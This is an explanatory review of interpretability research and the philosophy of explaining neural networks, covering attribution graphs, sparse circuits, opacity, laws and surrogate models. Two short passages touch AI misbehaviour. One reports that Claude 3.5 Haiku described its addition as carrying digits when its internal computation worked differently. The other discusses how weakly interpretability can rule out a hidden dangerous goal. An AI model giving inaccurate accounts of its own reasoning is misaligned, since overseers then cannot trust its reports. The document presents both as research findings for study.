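Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say this typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but reduces the explained behavior by only 20%. They score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features still in the graph. One graph scored 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

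### Testing a graph on the original network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial network that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the network answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the network seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

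To test the two-step route in the original network, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The network then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network can use the state to find the capital, but weaker evidence that it did so in the normal run, because strongly activating California features could favor Sacramento by a route the network doesn't usually take. But suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the features for capitals mostly unchanged, as the graph predicted.

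In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. In the case studies, they usually changed groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect. Success in such a test supports the rough outline of a graph but not each of its links.

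### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". It has two main routes:

1. One route works with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
2. The other route works with approximate sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.

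Together these are enough to find the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so a rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the right one. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the activations of some features. When they reversed those for a last digit of 6, the network output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the original tens digit. This supports the idea that the routes are separate, but it also shows that "near 92" is too simple a description, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. Other signals about size must have kept the tens digit at 9. Reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

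Lindsey and colleagues then asked the network how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its answer in this conversation had the same features as before, with an approximate sum instead of the carry that the network had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the network learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

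The reply is partly right, since the network does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The network may also carry a 1 in a part of the calculation that the graph leaves out, but the tests on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier also found little sign of a carry. A person's account of their own mental arithmetic can be wrong too, but with a network, researchers can compare the account with the calculation.

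### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the network was doing.

Attention is the largest gap. Because the method copies attention patterns from the original run, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)". It doesn't show how the network determined that 1945 was correct, which is what most people would want explained.

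Error nodes can also hide the important steps. One prompt used words with scrambled letters to ask for software that steals passwords, and the network refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can matter because it is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, which is another case of double prevention. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

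### From one prompt to a kind of behavior

A graph for "36+59=" explains one run. To explain how the network adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the links made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These links support a general claim about how the network adds, so the explanation is a model-kind explanation in Overton's sense.

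The kind turned out to include more than written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in an academic citation, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the network predicted 1998, which shows that the feature affected the answer. This use of the feature would have been hard to predict from arithmetic problems alone.

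Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can list every case. In other areas, the same behavior may involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap among prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. But only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing only the graphs would have underestimated how much the three runs had in common.

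The weights between features are harder to use outside arithmetic. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues can filter out such links by checking which features tend to be active together, but this would also remove real links in which one feature consistently switches another off.

### Networks trained to have fewer connections

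Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest networks.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other node stayed at its average activation. A node here is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) networks that predicted code equally well.

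One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same mark that began it, either single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either type. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

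The circuit did the task almost perfectly when Gao and colleagues froze the rest of the network. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact generally reduced performance on its task severely. This is more direct evidence than an attribution graph provides, because the researchers tested the network they want to explain rather than a replacement for it. But this task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues have explained what these components do in this task, but not everything they do.

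A second circuit detects whether a list of numbers is inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. The network detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This suggests that the network will fail to recognize nested lists when they are long. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network detects a nested list. If the list continues to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the network misses it. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full network failed as they had predicted.

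The same trick worked on dense networks of similar ability. These networks may use the same averaging procedure, and if so, the explanation covers a kind of network rather than a single one. But long lists could confuse them for other reasons, so Gao and colleagues would need to look inside the dense networks to check whether they use it.

Among networks of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had simpler circuits but predicted code less well. A sparse network therefore has to be larger to match a dense one, and Gao and colleagues describe their networks as extremely inefficient to train and run. Making the networks larger improved their predictions and simplified their circuits, but keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable ones. They have also begun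 training sparse networks to imitate dense ones layer by layer, which could help explain the networks people use, but these results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work, reporting that many single weights in sparse networks have an understandable role, which is much less common in dense networks. The useful figure is the share of nonzero weights that are understood. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, counting the zeros as understood would put the total at 99.9% even if none of the nonzero weights had been explained.

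*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons in a network trained on ordinary language. With all other neurons set to zero, the circuit gave the word "eat" 95% of the probability that the full network gave it. With only the circuit's neurons set to zero, the probability fell to 20% of its original value. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient, but other neurons can produce some of the probability without it.

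### The reconstructions in Overton's terms

The three main examples fit Overton's categories fairly well:

| | InceptionV1's curve detectors | Attribution graph for 36+59 | Circuit for closing quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Activations on real and artificial images | Activations on one prompt | Activations and errors on many prompts |
| Entities | Neurons in the first five layers | Features active in one run | 12 nodes in one network |
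| Kinds | Families of neurons, such as line detectors | Features of a type, such as "sum ends in 5" | Detectors for quotation marks and their type |
| Causal links | Weights between families | Activation times weight | 9 nonzero weights |
| Model | Edges form lines, and lines form curves | An approximate sum and a last digit determine the answer | Find the opening mark and copy its type |
| Theory | None | Partial | None |

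The attribution graph also has a weak link between entities and data, because its features belong to the replacement network and researchers infer from interventions that the original network has something similar. By itself, the graph gives only entity-entity explanations, so Ameisen and colleagues needed the other sums to support a general model.

Overton's theory level is mostly missing from these reconstructions, none of which explains why training produced this procedure and not another. But Ameisen and colleagues do derive one property of the addition model from a general principle. Suppose a feature adds a signal from the first number to a signal from the second, and is active when the total is above zero. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active for both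 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, which explains why the network needs intermediate features such as the one for 6 + 9. The argument resembles the proof that a network can't compute XOR without something like ReLU.

### The state of the field in late 2026

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. In particular, an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. They cite experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. Suddenly silencing the region disturbs other regions that depend on it,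 so the first experiment alone would give a misleading idea of the silenced region's role.

Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake with the feature for 6 + 9. They first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to come right after it was active in ordinary text. Suppressing the feature might not have revealed the error, because both interpretations predict fewer answers ending in 5. They found the error by testing the feature on other sums, since a feature for any sum ending in 5 should also respond to 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers can't list every case this way for a subject like refusals, so similar mistakes are probably harder to notice there.

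Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same under other conditions. They cite studies in which a network's algorithm remained fairly stable during training while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about the algorithm may then apply to a kind of network even though a claim about particular neurons does not.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for circuits. It compares a circuit's answers with the full network's on new prompts, and counts the network's mistakes among the answers the circuit should reproduce. This is the right standard for explaining a network, because a circuit that gets a sum right when the full network gets it wrong is a worse explanation of the network, even though it is better at arithmetic.

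*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, reports that most detailed reconstructions still cover small networks, narrow tasks or artificial problems. It also reports that patching activations gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of computation, while faster methods give rougher estimates. Human effort is another limit. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

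Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation of a network. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which seeks complete understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which looks for ways to make networks safer on particular tasks. They list incompleteness and scale as open problems for the field, and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers involved so many interactions that describing them faithfully would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

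Partial explanations can reveal a specific problem, but they are much less useful for ruling problems out. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a network, this would be only modest evidence that the network was safe. Suppose a network has a 10% chance of having a hidden dangerous goal, and the method has a 25% chance of detecting such a goal and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a hidden dangerous goal falls only to about 8%.

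## Laws, complexity and opacity

A faithful causal graph of one short answer from a large network may be far too big for anyone to read. Erasmus and colleagues hold that complexity can make an explanation hard to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. They reject the trade-off between accuracy and explainability described by many engineers, who conclude that complicated networks are unexplainable.

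### The complexity thesis

Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Something is an explanation because the explanans stands in a certain relation to the explanandum. For Hempel, the relation is deduction from laws, while for Salmon and the mechanists, the explanans describes the processes or mechanism behind the phenomenon.
2. Adding correct detail to the explanans does not break this relation.
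3. A more complicated explanation is therefore still an explanation, and the phenomenon is no less explainable than before.
4. For any output of a neural network, researchers can give an explanans that stands in one of these relations to it.
5. Complexity therefore does not make the outputs of networks unexplainable.

Deduction shows the second step most clearly. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table toward a magnet. A simple explanation cites the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones about magnetization, friction and motion, and add the ball's distance from the magnet. If the detailed laws together entail the simple one, then everything that followed from the simple law also follows from them.

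Erasmus and colleagues even accept explanations with irrelevant additions. If someone explains why salt dissolved and mentions that a witch had hexed it, the explanation is worse, but the conclusion still follows from the rest. The explanation would fail only if the person claimed that nothing but hexed salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues use other standards to separate good explanations from bad ones.

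The third step applies only to phenomena that already have an explanation. It doesn't show that everything has one, so the conclusion about networks depends mostly on the fourth step.

### Hempel's schemas and the mammogram network

To support the fourth step, Erasmus and colleagues apply each account to the network that grades breast tissue in mammograms. In Hempel's deductive form, the explanation looks roughly like this:

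```
Laws:         how the weights turn an image into scores;
              the program returns the label with the highest score
Conditions:   the brightness values of this image
Explanandum:  the network labels this image "dense"
```

They also list the output value among the conditions. It would be better to leave it out, because the deduction doesn't need it and including it assumes part of the answer.

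Hempel had a second schema, for laws that give only probabilities. A statistical law explains an event by making it likely, as when a high rate of breast cancer among women with a certain mutation explains why one of them developed it. Erasmus and colleagues use this schema to explain why the network is accurate, treating details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the training images as the particular facts. In the clinic, the network agreed with experts on 90% of scans when choosing among four grades and on 94% when choosing between dense and non-dense.

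Páez objects that Hempel meant this schema for single events, and that Erasmus and colleagues don't say how details of training could become statistical laws. The second objection is more serious, because no law they mention connects 41,479 training images to 90% agreement. Researchers learned the 90% figure by testing the network.

The statistical schema also fits the complexity thesis badly. Suppose a network is right about 95% of all scans but only 30% of those from one old scanner. The 95% figure could explain why it was right about a particular scan. If we then learn that the scan came from the old scanner, the probability drops to 30%. Hempel required a high probability, so by that standard the extra detail leaves us with no explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation is only less successful, but according to their own summary of Hempel, low probabilities explain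 nothing. The thesis holds here only if they drop Hempel's requirement.

### Páez's dilemma

According to Páez, the claim that networks are always explainable is either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output has one, so the claim is trivial. If an explanation is a true text that someone can give, Páez thinks the claim is false, because nobody can give such a text for a deep network.

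Erasmus and colleagues reject the first meaning too, though some philosophers do regard explanations as things in the world, which can't be right or wrong. On that view, every network has an explanation because the network exists, but people who call for explainable AI are asking for more. Erasmus and colleagues therefore have to show that someone can state a true explanation of a network. Páez doubts this mainly because a list of weights is not a law and nobody can check the values inside a network.

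### Is a list of weights a law?

Hempel held that a law can't be shorthand for a finite list of particular facts. "Every chair in this office is blue" may be true, but it only summarizes facts about the chairs and doesn't explain why any of them is blue. Páez says a description of a trained network is the same sort of statement, since it lists the weights (one is 1.5, another is -0.1, and so on) of a single artifact with a single purpose.

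This is a good objection to calling the weights laws. A defender could answer that the description covers every copy of the network and every possible image. Páez says elsewhere in the same chapter that networks resemble laws because they cover infinitely many inputs. But engineers treat the weights as a specification for each copy, not as a law that a wrong output could refute.

However, the deduction doesn't need the weights to be laws. Hempel's schema also has a place for particular conditions, which in the thermometer example include the facts about the glass tube. The weights can go there. For the small XOR network and the input (1, 1), the explanation becomes:

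```
General rules:  each middle neuron outputs ReLU(weighted sum + bias);
                the output neuron outputs a weighted sum
Conditions:     the six weights, the two biases, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1
Explanandum:    y = 2 - 2 = 0
```

The rules for neurons are general, although programmers chose them and they are hardly laws of nature. A bigger problem is that they contribute little to an explanation. They apply equally to a network with random weights, so everything training achieved is in the list of conditions.

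### Can anyone check the weights?

Páez's second reason is that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers. If we can't verify the weights, we can't establish that a text describing them is true. Páez supports this with the identifiability problem, in which many settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well.

The XOR network's weights can't be identified from its inputs and outputs alone, since swapping its two middle neurons leaves every output the same. A person who has the network's file doesn't need to infer the weights from this data, because they can read them directly.

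Like Kästner and Crook, Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) how unusual this access is. They add that the measurements are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable. A physicist with the same access could see and move every atom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the study of networks a "strange science" because researchers start with the equations and do experiments to make sense of them, whereas physicists observe a phenomenon and look for equations.

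Páez's claim holds for outsiders, such as customers of a company that keeps its weights secret, because they can't compare an explanation with the network. But the explanation could still be true, and factivity requires only truth, not that every reader can check it.

Páez also argues that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the inputs, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the XOR network, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. With thousands of pixels, such dependencies become impossible to follow. Erasmus and colleagues already accept this, but they hold that a person can have an explanation without understanding it, because understanding requires something more, such as a grasp of how the explanation's parts fit together.

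Anyone with the weights has a true explanatory text, if a computer file counts as a text. Reading out ten million weights at one per second would take nearly four months.

### Lack of access and inability to follow

Philosophers call a system opaque when people can't tell how it works, but they disagree about what this means. The best-known definition comes from Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

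In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds two parts of this definition unclear. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does or whether its result is correct. It is also hard to say which elements are relevant. If we divide a climate simulation into large steps, such as computing the state of the atmosphere at each moment, scientists can know the results. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but few of them seem relevant.

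Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more precise test, under which a process is opaque if people can't check all its steps by hand. Beisbart considers this too narrow. The digit classifier described earlier has 23,820 connections, and a person who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in about 66 hours. The classifier therefore wouldn't count as opaque under this test, but the person might still have no idea why the image counted as a 7. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

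A network can therefore be opaque because someone lacks access to it, because they can't follow it, or both:

| | Simple enough to follow | Too complex to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Person has the weights** | The XOR network on paper | The mammogram network, for its developers |
| **Person lacks the weights** | The XOR network behind a website | A secret commercial network, for its users |

Publishing the weights would solve the first problem but not the second. Páez treats the second problem as if it were the first when arguing about hidden values.

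### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that learns to handle new data picks up some of the structure in its training data, and its internal steps become an implicit explanation of its outputs. They call the ideal description of these steps the "ur-explanation".

They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at every layer. A description of the original XOR network's steps is therefore unfaithful to the alternative version, although both networks give the same outputs. For the input (0, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 in the original, and these values are swapped in the alternative.

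If "containing an explanation" just means having internal steps, Páez is right that it is trivial, since even a network with random weights has internal steps. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding, because a complete list of a network's equations matches every activation perfectly without making the network understandable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are also short enough to understand. They connect understanding with compression. A pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a long table of its later positions, and we learn more from them than from the table. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't explain it.

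A network may not have a short description that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks may have memorized answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Networks might also use "alien concepts" that affect their outputs but that people can't grasp even with help. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behavior, and in its weak form, most of it.

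They offer no argument that either form is true, and ask others to prove or refute them. But they say that research into the inner workings of networks can't succeed if the weak form is false. It is therefore well established that a long, true explanation exists for anyone with the weights, but only conjectured that a short one does.

### Explanation as unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees that the complexity thesis holds for the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues considered, but argues that it fails for the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account. Kitcher holds that scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Newton's patterns have blanks for masses, positions and velocities, and different values give the orbit of a planet or the path of a cannonball.

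Patterns unify more if they cover more phenomena, if there are fewer of them, and if they restrict more tightly what can fill their blanks. Complexity therefore matters directly, because each additional kind of premise makes a theory less explanatory.

Prasetya applies these criteria to the mammogram network. The network is strict, since only pixel values can fill its blanks. But it covers only images of breast tissue, and it has an enormous number of premises because Prasetya counts the information about each weight as a separate one. Prasetya concludes that the network's outputs have no unifying explanation.

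Prasetya's way of counting premises is questionable. A Newtonian description of a million stars needs a million masses but only one law of gravitation. Similarly, the weights could fill blanks in a single pattern, the equation g(Ax + b), which covers every network made of such neurons. But then the pattern is no longer strict. It rules out very little, because a large enough network with suitable weights can produce almost any outputs. So the network unifies poorly whether we fix the weights, which gives us too many premises, or leave them blank.

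The first of two replies Erasmus and Brunet (2022) give in *Interpretability and Unification* is that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may not advance understanding as much. This gives up an important part of Kitcher's account, which compares sets of patterns to exclude bad derivations, such as deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow. If any set that unifies a little is good enough, such derivations are harder to exclude.

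Their second reply is that unification is a property of theories, so we should look at AI research as a whole. They concede that there may be "no Newton or Darwin of AI today", but point out that researchers reuse the same methods. Gradient descent trains many kinds of network, and the mammogram network's architecture can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

These examples mainly show that some tools are widely useful, though it is fair to look beyond a single network. Gradient descent would be a unifying explanation if people could use it to derive what networks learn. Prasetya likewise says that the verdict could change if a smaller set of principles entailed the weights.

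### Why training is hard to follow

In one sense, people already have those principles. The training program, the starting weights and the training images in their order determine the final weights, apart from small rounding differences. But the only general way to derive the final weights is to run the training, and for the mammogram network the premises would include all 41,479 images.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why training is so hard to understand even for people with full access to it. They attribute this "learning opacity" to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

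Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to the starting point with a formula that biologists use for population growth, in which a generation of size x is followed by one of size 4x(1 - x). Starting from 0.51, the result after ten generations is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is nearly 1. For networks, they cite experiments in which researchers changed the range or spread of the random starting weights. In one, this changed the error on new data by up to 12%. In another, the network learned with only one of the two settings.

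Another is feedback, since the change in each weight depends on the other weights. In the earlier example of training the XOR network, one step changed the h2-to-y weight from -1.5 to -1.6. If the h1-to-y weight had been 1.25 instead of 1, the error would have been larger, and the same step would have changed the h2-to-y weight to -1.7. In a large network, millions of weights affect each other like this at every step.

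Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In one study, researchers altered a single training image in a way people couldn't see, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training rather than from people's limited access or abilities, and that some of it may be irreducible. This doesn't quite follow from their evidence, which mostly shows that researchers can't predict the effects of a choice without running the training. Their inability to predict these effects depends partly on which theories they have, and a better theory could change it.

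### A theory of deep learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Like Stein and Raidl, they think the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access. But they expect simple laws to hold for aggregate quantities, much as the gas laws relate pressure and volume without describing each molecule.

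One of their examples concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate normally changes with the width of the network, so researchers had to search for it again for each wider network. A mathematical analysis of very wide networks showed how to adjust the settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Researchers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The analysis also covers how to scale the starting weights, one of the choices that Stein and Raidl describe as mostly guesswork.

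In very simple networks, theory can even explain particular weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task is to multiply by 9. Any pair of weights with a product of 9 would work, such as 9 and 1. But when training steps are very small, a² - b² stays constant. If both weights start at 1, the difference is always 0, so both must end at 3. This explanation fits Hempel's deductive schema well because it derives the final weights from the starting weights and a general law about training. Simon and colleagues report similar conserved quantities in more realistic networks, although ordinary training preserves them only approximately.

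Another law concerns the curvature of the error, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Near the bottom of a valley, let w be a weight's distance from its best value and s the curvature. If the learning rate is η, one training step works like this:

```
new w = w - η * s * w = (1 - η*s) * w
```

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight w by -0.9, so w swings back and forth but gets closer to its best value. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies w by -1.1, and the swings grow. The boundary is a curvature of 20, or 2/η. When researchers train networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature typically rises until it is near 2/η and then stays there. This calculation explains why 2/η matters, but it took further work to explain why the curvature stops there without training breaking down. Theorists still lack a good quantitative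 account of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also discuss scaling laws, which relate a network's average error on new data to the amount of data, the network's size and the computation used in training. These are power laws, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times as much data cuts the error from 4 to 3.2, another tenfold increase should cut it to 2.56. Erasmus and colleagues needed this sort of law for their statistical explanation of accuracy. But nobody can yet reliably predict how steeply the error falls from the data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure it for each family of networks.

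Some regularities appear in very different systems, which strengthens the case for a general theory. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data prevents unifying explanations of training, and they found no studies of whether explanations of how networks learn still hold when the data change. Simon and colleagues' examples suggest that some aggregate patterns recur, but the same pattern can recur for different reasons.

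### What the theory would explain about one network

A mature theory would fill the level of Overton's scheme that circuit reconstructions mostly lack. It could explain why networks of a given kind, trained in a given way, share certain general properties, and an individual network would have those properties because it belongs to that kind.

For example, when researchers train a classifier for long enough, the activations in its last hidden layer often form a tight cluster for each label, and the clusters' centers are equally far apart. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have explained why this happens when training minimizes a common measure of error plus a small penalty on large weights. If the mammogram network were trained this way, its activations for the four grades should cluster at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

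This would explain where the "dense" cluster lies in relation to the others, but not why a particular patient's scan ended up in it. The same geometry would appear in a network that sorted animals into four species. To explain the patient's result, researchers would have to find out what the earlier layers detected in her scan.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They consider it almost hopeless to track individual weights in practical networks, and say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

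Averages can also hide the cases that people most want explained. The altered training image that changed 16 answers might have barely affected the network's average error on thousands of other images. A law about average error could then fit the network equally well before and after the change, and would not explain why any of the 16 answers changed.

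## Simplified explanations and the people who use them

A list of a large network's weights is a true explanation that nobody can use, and general laws of training do not explain individual answers. People who want to know why a network gave a particular answer therefore usually get a simplified explanation, often from a surrogate, which is a simpler program built to imitate the network.

### Must a simple explanation be false?

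Hempel required the statements in an explanation to be true, a condition philosophers call factivity. Without it, chemists could still explain fire by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a surrogate can't be completely true, because if it matched the original program perfectly, people could use it and discard the original. Rudin concludes that "explanations must be wrong". If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know which.

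This argument confuses matching a model's outputs with matching its calculation. The two XOR networks described earlier give the same four outputs through different calculations, and a surrogate can also copy every output without copying the calculation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, gives a practical example. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions that ends in a label. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed that any random forest can be converted into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. Rudin could reply that people should then use the tree. That is good advice if the tree is short, but even the smallest exact tree may have too many branches to read.

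An explanation can also be simple because it covers less. For example, the XOR network's output on the input (1, 0) can truthfully be explained by saying that changing x1 to 0 would have changed it. Rudin's argument applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole program.

Rudin advises using programs that people can read from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions such as bail. American courts use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Rudin's advice is harder to follow for photographs, where deep networks have a large advantage.

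### A decision tree fitted to a network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that builds a surrogate tree for a network using only its inputs and outputs. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples, records the answers, and searches for the question that best separates examples with different answers. A question can have the form "are at least two of these three things true?" If few examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates more that fit the branch and runs the network on those too.

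TREPAN decides which branch to extend next with this formula:

```
priority = share of inputs reaching the branch * (1 - fidelity there)
```

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, has a priority of 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. In the experiments, TREPAN stopped at 15 questions or when nearly all the inputs at each branch had the same label.

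On records of 303 heart patients, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the trees 81.8%. They agreed on 94.1% of patients and disagreed on about 18. If there were only two possible diagnoses, one side was right in each disagreement, so the network must have been right in about 13 and the trees in about 5. The surrogate trees therefore imitated the network well but missed what made it more accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate scored 0.92 for closeness to the network but was worse than the network at predicting the actual costs.

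The heart trees had about 12 questions on average, so a doctor could read one. A hospital could replace the network with the surrogate and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy, which partly supports Rudin. But Craven and Shavlik needed the network to find such a good tree, since a standard method that learned trees directly from the patient records was right only 71.0% of the time.

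### Useful falsehoods

Physicists often explain how a block slides down a ramp by assuming there is no friction, though every real ramp has some. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealization. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates can explain networks in the same way.

One of Fleisher's examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as if they had no effect on each other. Molecules do affect each other, but at low pressure and high temperature the effect is tiny, so the law is accurate enough. Leaving the effect out also shows that it hardly matters under those conditions.

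The philosopher Angela Potochnik gives another example. Vampire bats share blood with neighbors that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which a bat benefits from sharing because others later share with it. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the benefit of sharing harder to see.

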